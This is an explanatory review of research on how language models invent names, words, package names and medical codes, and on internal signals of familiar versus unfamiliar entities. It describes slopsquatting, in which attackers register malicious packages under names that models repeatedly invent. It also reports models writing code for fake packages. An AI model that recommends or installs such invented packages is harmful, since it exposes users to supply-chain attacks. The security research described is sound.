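Huang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning (further training) five open models from 2024 on a small set of new facts. They divided fictitious people into five groups and gave each group its own pair of facts, such as a city and a language. The training data contained the first fact for everyone but the second for only 20% of the people. For the remaining 80%, they checked how highly each model ranked the group's second fact among ten candidates. A score of 0 means the model always ranked it first.

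| Model | City and its real language | City and a wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

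Five of the ten candidates are of the right type, so a model that had learned to answer with a colour, but not which one, would score about 2. Fifteen of the 20 scores for arbitrary pairs are below 1.5, so the models usually learned these associations, from as few as four people per group. But Qwen2 largely failed on two of the four arbitrary pairings. All five models did much better with real languages, probably because they already connected Paris with French before the experiment.

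One can object to calling the bad inferences hallucinations. Everyone in a group shared the same second fact in the training data, so a person who had seen only those data might well make the same guess. Raul is also fictitious, so there is no truth about which language he codes in. But this objection partly supports the proposal, because whether an inference is sound or spurious depends on how the world works, and these small training sets contain nothing that distinguishes the two.

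### How a transformer fills the gap

To find out why models learn such associations so readily, Huang and colleagues analysed a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. The head uses a *value matrix* to read information from a position and an *output matrix* to turn it into a prediction. The head applies one directly after the other, so multiplying them into one matrix gives a model that can express the same functions. Theorists often do this to simplify their calculations.

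The simplification affected whether the model could infer missing facts. A test used 80 people in 20 groups of four, and the training data gave both facts for only one person in each group. Both versions learned the training facts perfectly. The version with separate matrices also got every missing fact right, while the combined version assigned equal probability to all 20 possible answers.

This happens because many different matrices fit the training data, and gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends to reach some of them rather than others. When it adjusts one combined matrix, it tends towards the solution with the smallest *Frobenius norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. When it adjusts two factors, it tends towards the solution with the smallest *nuclear norm*, the sum of the singular values, which is low when a few patterns account for the whole matrix.

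A simplified case with two people shows the difference. Training fixes three of the four entries at 1 and leaves $x$, the link between Raul and French, open:

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | $x$ |

The Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{3 + x^2}$, which is smallest at $x = 0$, so the combined version learns nothing about Raul's language. For $x \le 1$, the nuclear norm is $\sqrt{4 + (1 - x)^2}$, which falls from 2.24 at $x = 0$ to 2 at $x = 1$. It rises again for larger $x$, so its minimum is at $x = 1$, where the two columns are identical and one pattern describes both people. The version with two matrices therefore fills in "French". It would fill in "Java" the same way, because the calculation contains no information about causes.

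Huang and colleagues also prove that the right answer's lead over its rivals depends only on the ratio of people with both facts to people with one. In the 80-person test, that ratio is 1 to 3, and the lead is at least $\sqrt{1/3}$, or 0.58, compared with at least 1 for the training facts. A single complete example per group is enough to produce the association.

This explains precisely how productive generalization and false facts could have the same origin, but the proof covers only the small model. Actual transformers also keep the two matrices separate, but they have many layers and MLPs, which seem to carry out much of the recall. The experiments with the five larger models measured only their answers, not their internal computations. They show that similar training produces both kinds of inference, but the two could still depend on different mechanisms.

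### Training a model without names

If the two abilities depend on each other, a model that never learns facts about people and places should also lack some other skills. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained such models from scratch. A program replaced the names in the training text with numbered placeholders such as PERSON184. A name kept the same placeholder throughout a document but got a new one in the next, so the model could follow a story without learning anything lasting about its characters. The program left dates and numbers unchanged. After checking 50 documents, the researchers estimated that it had missed 10 to 13% of the names.

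They trained models of five sizes, from 135 million to 3 billion parameters, each with a standard counterpart trained on the original text. They then fine-tuned every model for each test. The table gives the accuracy of the two 1.7-billion-parameter models, which were trained on the most text, 20 billion subword tokens.

| Test | Standard model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA facts, from memory | 33.8% | 3.7% |
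| SQuAD questions, from memory | 27.5% | 1.9% |
| LAMA facts, with a text containing the answer | 38.9% | 45.6% |
| SQuAD questions, with a text containing the answer | 49.8% | 56.7% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 43.1% | 48.3% |
| PIQA (how physical objects behave) | 75.0% | 80.7% |

Recall of facts about named things almost disappeared, while reading and everyday reasoning improved. The knowledgeless models also abstained more often when a search had returned the evidence. In a pair of models trained on 10 billion subword tokens, the knowledgeless model abstained on 19% of one set of questions and its counterpart on 11%, but the knowledgeless model still scored higher (44.9 against 35.7). Randomly masking words and shuffling names brought only marginal gains, so not every way of damaging the text has this effect.

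Part of the collapse in recall may come from the test itself, because Cohen and colleagues also replace names in the questions, and a question about where PERSON184 was born can't be answered from memory. The placeholders could also make reading easier, because each one shows whether it stands for a person, a place or something else, which narrows the possible answers. The researchers report that the trends held when they varied the anonymization at test time, but the scores in the table don't separate these effects from what the model has stored.

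The models also kept a great deal of knowledge. PIQA and CommonsenseQA depend on facts about ordinary objects, which the models presumably learned from text. Training removed the facts attached to names, but factual recall in general may have survived. This fits Huang and colleagues' account quite well, since a model whose training text never includes "Raul" or "Paris" cannot learn to connect them, whatever mechanism it would have used.

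It is also unclear what happened to productive generalization, because none of these tests requires a model to form a new word. Reading a passage and choosing a sensible answer are different skills from forming "friquishness". A wug test on each pair of twins would be more informative. New names are a harder case, because replacing names with placeholders removes not only the facts about Robert Lewandowski but also most of the Polish surnames from which a model could learn to form "Lewandowicz".

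## What do invented names look like, and how common are they?

The fabricated surname "Lewandowicz" combines a real stem with a real Polish ending. Most names that language models invent also join real parts in a real pattern. Separating the parts shows where the error lies, and the pattern is often correct.

### Invented words in Irish and Greek

When Irish joins two nouns, the first consonant of the second noun often softens, and the spelling marks this with an "h". In *Synthetic Fluency*, Castilho, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT 4.0 and its smaller Mini version translate English texts about wind turbines, computer chips and synthetic life into Irish. For "windmill", Mini wrote "gaothmhoill". "Gaoth" means "wind", and the second part is a real noun, "moill", with its "m" correctly softened to "mh". But "moill" means "delay" and only looks like the English word "mill".

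The two models invented 63 nouns and 10 verbs. Mini produced 52 of these 73 words, and the larger model produced 21. Eleven of the larger model's 15 nouns followed the Irish rules for building words, compared with 19 of Mini's 48. These numbers come from conditions that encourage invention. General news texts had produced no invented words in a pilot test, so the researchers chose technical texts. They also told the models to translate every word except names, and to try again if they left any in English.

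| Invented noun | Intended meaning | Parts | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| gaothmhoill | windmill | "wind" + "delay" | The second noun is the wrong one |
| blaide | blades | English "blade", respelled the Irish way | Irish already has "lanna" |
| micririaltóir | microcontroller | "micro-" + "controller" | "Rialtóir" is a person, not a device |
| dippaí | dips | "dip" + a plural ending | Doubled "p" and the wrong ending |

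"Blaide" resembles the "ringed" of Berko's preschoolers, because the model failed to recall the existing word. "Micririaltóir" is more like "cannibalizable", because Castilho and colleagues found no official Irish term for the concept. Only "dippaí" breaks the rules, though the line between following and breaking them is not always clear. The researchers rejected "evoláid" ("evolution") because the Irish alphabet lacks "v", but accepted "inventiú" ("invention"), which also contains a "v".

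Greek poems contained more successful inventions. In *LLMs Got Rhythm?*, Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina (2026) asked models for verses with particular kinds of rhyme. Claude 4.5 invented "pyrafi" ("fire-coloured"), apparently by analogy with "chrysafi" ("gold-coloured"), and "tharrama", which seems to blend the words for "courage" and "dawn". Other inventions, such as "tsiglo", sound Greek but have no apparent meaning. Apart from some English nonsense from Llama models, all the inventions followed the sound patterns of Greek.

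Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina give no counts, but they report that Claude 4.5 invented many words and GPT-4o very few. They suggest that capable models coin words when no existing word fits a strict rhyme, and that models that invent more boldly also get better results. Their own figures contradict the second point. When a program checked the rhymes and sent back errors, Claude 4.5 produced a valid poem 34.6% of the time and GPT-4o 42.3%.

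### How models build package names

A software package is a bundle of reusable code that programmers download by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Invented package names are easier to count than most invented names, because the registry lists which packages exist. They are also a security risk. If models keep recommending a package that does not exist, an attacker can register a malicious one under that name. This is known as *slopsquatting*.

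Many invented names take the name of a real project and add a word that vaguely suggests an improvement. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) lists "pyyamlplus" and "sklearn-ai", which are based on PyYAML and scikit-learn. Others join two common programming words, like "vectorcache". Invented names also often draw on the prompt. In *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025), 52 to 57% of them, depending on the model, were close in meaning to a word in the prompt.

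Some invented names are almost right. Models often told users to install "huggingface-cli" when the correct form was "huggingface_hub[cli]". According to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, the researcher Bar Lanyado registered a harmless package under the wrong name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months.

Models can also use a real name for the wrong kind of thing. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, extracted 48,494 package names from code that six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, had written in the programming language Rust. They classified 22.23% as nonexistent, but about 45% of these were real parts of Rust, such as "thread", which comes with the language instead of as a separate package.

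The 22% figure is probably too high. A correct Rust program can refer to "thread" by its short name after importing it, so some of these cases may not be errors. The most frequent "inventions" also include "trefcell", "thashset" and "tu32", which are the real names RefCell, HashSet and u32 with a stray "t" in front. The extraction program may have misread "\t", the code for a tab. Counting errors like these would also help explain why Qwen2.5-Coder had almost the same rate with 0.5 billion parameters (20.4%) as with 32 billion (20.1%).

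After excluding names that are real parts of Rust, Zheng and colleagues found that 86% of the remaining cases were within five single-character changes of an existing package. A third lacked a hyphen that the nearest real name has, as in "httpresponse" for "http-response". This suggests that models slightly misremember real names, but some of the similarity may be chance, because registries are so crowded that almost any short name has a close neighbour. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, notes that PyPI and npm together hold about five million names. He found that 81 of the 104 invented names he examined were within two changes of a registered one.

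### How often models invent packages

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, examined 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. *PackMonitor* (2026) gives the overall share as 19.7%, with 205,474 different invented names.

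Models often repeated the same invented names. IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025) describes a test in which researchers took 500 prompts that had produced invented packages and ran each one ten more times. In this test, 43% of the invented names came back every time. Many invented names are therefore high-probability outputs for their prompts rather than unlucky random draws.

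In April 2026 Churilov gave the same programming questions to five newer models, and in November he checked the package names they produced against the live registries. The table shows the percentage of package mentions that were invented.

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 3.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 4.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64 | 2.74 | 4.77 |
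| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 4.80 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95 | 2.67 | 5.02 |

The best of these models matches the best one from the 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo, whose rate was 3.59%. The gap between open and commercial models has closed, but the only open model here is DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters, and smaller open models may still do much worse. Nobody seems to have published comparable rates for the commercial models of late 2026.

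Earlier versions of Churilov's study reported rates of 4.62 to 6.10%, but about a fifth of the supposed inventions turned out to be false alarms. For example, Python programmers install "opencv-python" but write "import cv2", so a correct line of code can look like a reference to a nonexistent package. Churilov took his extraction method from the 2024 study, so that study's rates may be too high for the same reason. In that case, commercial models have probably not improved.

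All five models invented the same 104 names. Churilov suggests that this overlap comes from shared training text and from naming conventions that models extend too far. One example is "@ember/service", a real component of the Ember framework that programmers cannot install separately.

Numerical codes give a model fewer clues than names do, because the model can learn a code's format but, as with birthdays, has to memorize the digits. SNOMED, a standard medical vocabulary, has a numerical code for each concept. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) asked Claude and GPT-5.2 models to supply the codes for expressions in medical texts. Working from memory, the models produced nonexistent codes 11 to 19% of the time. When the study counted each distinct code only once, the share rose to between 19 and 53%, presumably because the models repeated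 common codes they had learned correctly. When the models could look codes up, the errors almost disappeared, and Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet each invented only one code.

### How researchers build nonexistent names

To test how models respond to invented names from users, researchers need many names that look real. For PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen used one method to invent technical terms and another to invent names of entities such as events and conferences.

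To invent a term, a program splits real words at common prefixes and suffixes, then joins pieces from different words. For example, it combines "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule". It then replaces a word in an existing term with the result, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". The replacement can also be a real word, as in "levamisole dermatitis".

For entities, the program looks for short word sequences that occur in many names of the same type, such as "Battle for" or "Methods in". It uses these as templates and fills them with rarer words from other names, producing "Battle for Wagner" and "Methods in Intelligent Human". The method resembles productive word formation, but the program uses no grammar or information about meaning, so it also produces names like "Hama Battle of Fort".

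Jung and Gonen then searched for every name in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion subword tokens from websites, books, academic papers and other sources. They tried four patterns of capital letters and discarded any name that appeared even once. This left 62,411 names, of which 36,901 were terms. The paper's text lists 25,890 entities, but the counts in its table add up to 25,510, which fits the total.

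Two fluent English speakers rated a sample of the invented names and some rare real ones from 1 to 5. For plausibility, invented terms scored 3.89 and real terms 3.50, while invented entities scored 3.71 and real entities 4.29. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the sample was small, and the raters' agreement on the plausibility of terms was barely above chance. The invented entities were clearly less specific than the real ones (2.64 against 3.62). A model could therefore use vagueness as a clue that an entity is fake, though this would not help with a name like "Roman Lewandowicz".

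### Why the question matters

Jung and Gonen tested 21 models, six of them on the full set. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each answer treated the invented thing as real without enough caution. The table shows the percentage of answers that did.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
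| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 13.8 | 10.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 20.8 | 16.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 22.8 | 50.5 | 23.7 | 38.5 | 33.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.5 | 73.3 |
| **Average** | **16.2** | **33.4** | **22.0** | **28.7** | **25.1** |

Gemma 3 raises all the averages, but every model did worse when asked what something means than when asked whether it exists. A good answer to "Where did the Battle for Wagner take place?" has to reject the assumption that the battle happened, but the wording prompts the model to name a place. The effect was largest in gpt-oss-20b (2025). With its reasoning set to low, it treated invented entities as real 4.7% of the time when asked whether they exist, but 80.4% when asked where they were.

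Presupposition can't be the whole explanation. "When did it happen?" also assumes that something happened, yet Llama 3.1 8B accepted invented names less often with that question than when asked directly whether they exist. Jung and Gonen suggest that questions about dates have fewer plausible answers than questions about meanings.

Questions about meaning may also go wrong so often because a model can infer what some invented terms would mean from their parts. Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so anyone who knows both words can work out what "levamisole dermatitis" would be. A model that confidently explains the phrase is marked as hallucinating, even though it has correctly understood a potential term. On a smaller sample that separates terms from entities, five of the six models accepted terms more often than entities when asked about meaning. Some of the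 33.4% may therefore be productive generalization working as it should, though this does not explain why a model would give a date or place for a battle that never happened.

The best models rarely claim to know an invented name when the question is more neutral. Münch, Safaei and colleagues made up 200 names of bacteria for *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*. Some were obvious fakes like "Blue Apple", while others combined a real genus with an invented species, as in "Escherichia phantasmus". They asked 57 models how much they knew about each one. The strongest models claimed moderate or extensive knowledge in at most 0.5% of their answers, and the weakest in about 65%. But a model that rates its own knowledge correctly in this test may still describe an invented bacterium when a user assumes that it exists.

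### When caution is not knowledge

A model that refused every question would score a perfect 0% on PhantomBench, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model can tell invented things from real ones. Jung and Gonen therefore also asked about common real things, which occur at least 500 times in Dolma. The three most cautious models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to decline more of these questions than the other models did, so part of their success may come from a general reluctance to answer.

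Declining doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Jung and Gonen found false or invented claims about something related in 11 of the 64 answers they inspected in which models had declined. When asked about a "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B generated an answer that correctly expressed doubt that it had happened, but then included a dubious story about a Delta plane grounded by a train derailment.

### What "nonexistent" means here

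The names in PhantomBench are absent from Dolma, but that doesn't prove they refer to nothing real. Dolma contains nothing written after 2023, and many local events never reach the web. Dolma may also mention a real thing under a slightly different name. "Battle for Wagner", for example, resembles the battles of Fort Wagner in the American Civil War, and a user who typed it might well mean one of those. Jung and Gonen acknowledge that some of the names may be real.

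These names are more accurately described as unfamiliar than as nonexistent. Consistent with this, the rates at which models declined questions about invented names correlated strongly with their rates for rare real names (0.755) and only weakly with their rates for common ones (0.322). The benchmark is therefore useful for studying obscure real entities, but a good score does not show that a model can detect nonexistence.

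Even with an official registry, whether a name counts as invented depends on the date. Churilov found that 161 of the package names he had first counted as invented belonged to packages that existed when the models wrote the names. Of 2,282 names that matched no package at that time, 25 were registered within about six months.

### Accepting a fake package

With package registries, researchers can test how models respond to invented names in a prompt with much less doubt about which names are real. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, asked 17 open models for code that used nonexistent packages. One prompt asked for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", and 16 of the 17 models went along with the request. DeepSeek V3.2 gave an installation command, invented settings and a security tip.

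Across all 17 models, prompts containing invented package names led the models astray 94% of the time for JavaScript and 63% for Python. When the prompt contained a misspelled real name, the models went wrong only 14% of the time because they usually noticed the error and corrected it. They refused only one of 1,547 requests that they could have fulfilled.

The wording of the prompt mattered here too. Across all the impossible requests in the test, the models produced baseless code 64% of the time when the prompt presented the task as an example for internal documentation, and 43% of the time when the user claimed to be learning the language. Dasu and colleagues conclude that models comply when a task sounds like approved, routine work.

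DeepSeek V3.2 had very different results in the two package studies. It invented 2.93% of the JavaScript packages it chose itself, but accepted all 22 fake JavaScript and Rust packages in this test. (DeepSeek may have switched to a newer model during Churilov's run.) A model that chooses its own packages can use popular ones it has read about many times, so most of its choices are real. In the second test, every name is fake, and the model can succeed only by noticing that. A low rate of invention is therefore weak evidence that a model will recognize fake names given to it.

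Larger models were much better at recognizing some impossible requests. For algorithms that break a mathematical limit and similar contradictions, the failure rate fell from 84% in models of up to about 7 billion parameters to 32% in those of at least 80 billion. For nonexistent packages, features and other plausible inventions, it fell only from 88% to 61%. This difference makes sense because a model can apply a mathematical principle to an algorithm it has never seen, but it can't use a principle to work out whether someone has registered a package called "dotenv-vault-lite".

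## Where do models tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones?

A model's activations for an invented name may differ from those for a name common in its training data, even when the model processes the invented name as if it were real. Single words are a good place to start looking, because they pose the same problem on a smaller scale. A tokenizer may split "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", and no single piece shows whether the three form a word.

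### Real words and shuffled ones

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied this in Llama 2 7B (2023), which has 32 layers. They collected 10,000 English words that the model's tokenizer splits into two, three or four pieces. To make nonwords, they shuffled the pieces among the words but kept each piece in its usual position. For example, "ing" from the end of "directing" could only end a nonword. The words and nonwords therefore contained much the same pieces in the same positions, but in different combinations.

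The probe took the vector at the last piece of a word, found the four most similar vectors among labelled examples, and used their labels to classify the word. In the first layers, its accuracy was hardly better than guessing. Accuracy rose quickly between layers 2 and 6 and stayed high until about layer 20, with a peak of 89% at layer 13. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B showed similar trends.

The probe might only be detecting pieces that rarely occur together. To check, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test at the second-to-last piece of longer words. Most nonwords already contain an unusual combination by that point, but accuracy reached only 61%. So most of the difference appears when the word is complete.

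The probe's mistakes suggest that it detects whether a word is familiar rather than whether it is real. It classified the real word "Unitarianism" as gibberish and the nonwords "quadruropic" and "nonwith" as words. Kaplan and colleagues report that the real words it missed were often rare and complex, while the nonwords it accepted typically resembled real words.

The test also doesn't separate whether a word is familiar from whether it is well formed. Shuffling pieces mostly produces strings that couldn't be English words, so the probe could succeed by detecting bad form. "Cannibalizable" would be a better test, since it is well formed but hardly anyone has used it. Kaplan and colleagues also tried a published set of nonwords designed to look plausible to people, and the probe separated those from real words even more easily. But these nonwords were not built from the same pieces as the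 real words, so the probe may have relied on differences in the pieces.

### An inner lexicon

Kaplan and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of an *inner lexicon*, a store of words larger than the tokenizer's list of pieces. On this view, the model combines "un", "h" and "appiness" at the last piece and then retrieves a vector for the whole word.

They tested this by inserting the vector from the last piece of a word into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. The model had never received such a vector as input, yet with vectors from layers 5 to 7 it wrote the complete word in up to 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked. Those words may be missing from the lexicon, or the model may represent them in a way that this method can't detect. In a later experiment on Arabic text, the method recovered only 16% of the words tested.

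Newer work casts doubt on the idea of retrieval. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split common words artificially and compared the result with the model's vector for the intact word. In Llama 2 7B, "po" + "or" produced nearly the same vector as "poor", but the vector for "err" + "or" was not close to that for "error". Both splits end in "or", so any difference must come from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter then copied the output of the second layer's attention heads from the successful word to the failed one. Across 6,409 such pairs, this moved the failed word's final vector 53% of the way towards the successful word.

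The MLP in the same layer then combines this information with the last piece. When Busigin and Pinter gradually raised the MLP's contribution from zero to its normal size, the similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. We would expect a jump if the MLP were looking up an entry in a list. They conclude that the model computes the word's vector from its pieces. They found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested.

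*Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) also found that models usually recognize the beginning of a word before the whole word, and describes the lexicon as compositional instead of a list of words and nonwords. (Kaplan and colleagues already called theirs a "soft" lexicon, in which several vectors combine to form a word.)

A model that computes words from their pieces can attempt a new word such as "friquishness", for which a model that could only retrieve stored words would have nothing to retrieve. How well the attempt succeeds may depend on how the tokenizer splits the word. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) gives two made-up Italian words as examples. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", a real Italian diminutive ending, but cuts "silargloipe" into four pieces with no recognizable meaning.

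### Players, films, songs and cities

Besides whether a name is a possible word, we can ask whether the model knows any facts about the person or thing it names. Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 8,448 songs and 7,904 cities from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They asked each model to complete statements about these entities, such as who directed a film or which country a city is in. They classified an entity as *known* if the model got at least two attributes right and *unknown* if it got all of them wrong, and discarded entities with exactly one correct answer.

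The labels "known" and "unknown" are therefore relative to a particular model. All the unknown entities in this dataset are real but obscure. Some labels are wrong, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge, because a model can guess an attribute correctly or fail to retrieve one it has stored.

They then recorded the activations at the last subword token of each name and used sparse autoencoders to break them down into latents. For each latent, they calculated a *separation score*, which is the share of unknown entities that activate it minus the share of known entities that do:

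$$s = f_{\text{unknown}} - f_{\text{known}}$$

A score of 1 would mean that every unknown entity activates the latent and no known entity does. To find latents for known entities, they reversed the subtraction.

A latent can have a high score for players only because it responds to unusual surnames. Ferrando and colleagues therefore calculated the score separately for each of the four types and ranked each latent by its lowest score. The table shows this ranking for two hypothetical latents.

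| | Players | Films | Songs | Cities | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A, unknown entities | 80% | 75% | 70% | 65% | |
| Latent A, known entities | 10% | 15% | 20% | 10% | |
| **Latent A, score** | **0.70** | **0.60** | **0.50** | **0.55** | **0.50** |
| Latent B, unknown entities | 95% | 90% | 90% | 30% | |
| Latent B, known entities | 5% | 5% | 10% | 20% | |
| **Latent B, score** | **0.90** | **0.85** | **0.80** | **0.10** | **0.10** |

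Latent B has a higher average than latent A (0.66 against 0.59), but it is almost useless for cities, so the method ranks latent A higher. Ferrando and colleagues also excluded latents active on more than 2% of random subword tokens, since those probably respond to something other than names.

In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The lowest score of each layer's best latent followed the same trend, so the most general latents were also in the middle layers. The two top-scoring latents, one for known and one for unknown entities, came from layers 13 and 15. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B (both 2024) gave similar results, although a different group had trained the sparse autoencoders for Llama.

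The latents also activated on kinds of names that were not used to select them. For example, the known-entity latent activated on "Dropbox", and the unknown-entity latent activated on the made-up "Myroskian Sea".

### Songs from after the cutoff

Ferrando and colleagues also tested the latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The models can't have learned anything about these songs, so this test doesn't depend on how they answered questions.

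| Share of the songs that activated | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the known-entity latent | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| the unknown-entity latent | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, but the unknown-entity latents did not activate on many of the songs. In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the songs activated neither latent. In Gemma 2 9B, the known-entity latent was active on more than a fifth of the songs. Some of these cases may be reasonable, because a new song can have the same title as an old one, and many titles are ordinary phrases.

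Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, measured the two Gemma 2 2B latents again on 800 entities that Ferrando and colleagues had held back for testing. The AUROC was 0.874 for the known-entity latent and 0.745 for the unknown-entity latent. For a latent that is simply on or off, AUROC and the separation score measure the same thing:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + s}{2}$$

An AUROC of 0.745 would then correspond to a separation score of 0.49. For example, a latent active on 60% of unknown entities and 11% of known ones would have this score. So the result holds on new entities, but the unknown-entity latent is only a moderately good detector.

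The latents might also be measuring something simpler, namely how predictable the last piece of a name is from the text before it. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text and found what they call negligible correlations, at most 0.067, between the latents' activations and the probability of the current subword token. For the unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was zero. The known-entity latent in the same model had the 0.067 correlation, but it was active on only 0.6% of subword tokens, which limits how strongly it can correlate with token probability. If this latent were simply on or off, a correlation of 0.067 would mean that the average probability was almost 0.9 standard deviations higher where it was active. Predictability may therefore explain part of the known-entity signal.

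### Near misses

The most striking examples differ from a famous name by a letter or a word:

| Activates the known-entity latent | Activates the unknown-entity latent |
|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Michael Joordan |
| *12 Angry Men* | *20 Angry Men* |
| "Yellow Submarine" | "Turquoise Submarine" |

All the names on the right are well formed. Someone could be called Joordan, and a song could be called "Turquoise Submarine". A latent that only detected badly formed names would miss them, and so would one that responded to any name resembling a famous one. The latent in Gemma 2 2B seems to depend on the exact name, at least in these examples. Ferrando and colleagues chose the examples as illustrations and don't report how often near misses activate the latent.

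But a user who types "Michael Joordan" almost certainly means Michael Jordan, and models can often repair such errors in ordinary words. When Kaplan and colleagues introduced typos like "develoment", the vector at the word's last piece matched the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases. An active unknown-entity latent therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has failed to identify the person, because another part of the activations may already represent the basketball player.

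The signal also depends on which name a prompt uses for the same thing. Che and Li asked Gemma 2 2B about 500 entities under both a common name and a rare alias, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for a video game. With the common names, the known-entity latent was more active and the model's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher. Because both names refer to the same entity, and any facts the model has stored about it are the same, the latent is better described as responding to familiar names than to familiar things.

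### How early is the information there?

The layer where a signal appears depends on how researchers look for it. A latent is one direction, whereas a probe can combine every number in the vector. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, a linear probe on Gemma 2 2B's chat version perfectly separated questions about real and fabricated entities from layer 5 onwards. But the test used only 100 questions, and many of the fabricated names were obvious, such as the country "Norlandia". A latent in layer 22 was active on 88% of the fabricated entities and none of the real ones, which gives it a separation score of 0.88. That is much higher than the 0.49 above, but obscure real entities are probably harder to separate from known ones than obvious fabrications are.

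The signal seems to be general. In the Bielik models, probes trained on one type of entity, such as writers, and tested on another, such as musicians, had an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, depending on the model. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) compared questions that models could and couldn't answer in several languages, and found the difference in the middle and upper-middle layers in each language. Together, these results suggest that probes can read familiarity quite early in the network, and that the most general single directions appear towards the middle.

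### Making a famous person unfamiliar

*Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yamashita, Ito and colleagues, 2025) used these latents to make models forget. Companies may have to remove information about a person from a model, but retraining it without that information is too expensive. The usual alternative is to train the model not to produce the information, which can leave the facts stored in the model.

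Yamashita and colleagues instead trained the model to process the person's name as if it were unfamiliar. They found their own latents by comparing known people with made-up ones, and kept those with a separation score above 0.4 in either direction. Then they adjusted the model's weights until a name like "Stephen King" activated the unknown-entity latents and no longer activated the known-entity ones. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, averaged over 100 people.

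| Model | Target person, before | Target person, after | Other knowledge, before | Other knowledge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1 | 46.8 | 83.9 | 83.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.1 | 57.1 | 83.7 | 82.2 |

This was more selective than the other methods tested. The best of those lowered Llama's score to 56.9 with a similar effect on other knowledge. Training directly against the facts reduced the activity of the known-entity latents but didn't raise that of the unknown-entity latents.

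The latents are therefore connected to recall closely enough to be a useful training target. But the models still answered about half the questions about the people they were supposed to forget, and the training may have changed much more than the latents. Yamashita and colleagues also tested only people, so the method may not work for songs or cities. Whether the latents normally influence a model's answers is a separate question. Che and Li found that they had little effect at the values they take on ordinary text.

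### Do words and names share a mechanism?

For both words and names, the signal appears at the last subword token, after early attention heads have gathered the earlier pieces. It is also strongest at a similar depth, peaking at layer 13 of 32 for words in Llama 2 7B and from about layer 9 of 26 for names in Gemma 2 2B. Kaplan and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding by Feucht and colleagues that models "forget" the earlier pieces of both long words and multi-word names once they reach the end.

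Recall also appears to depend on correctly combining the pieces of a word. Kaplan and colleagues split the names of countries into two pieces and asked Llama 2 7B for their capitals. It answered 88% correctly. Accuracy fell to 41% when they removed the MLP outputs that matched the country's name, which were about 5% of the total, but only to 74% when they removed the same number of random MLP outputs.

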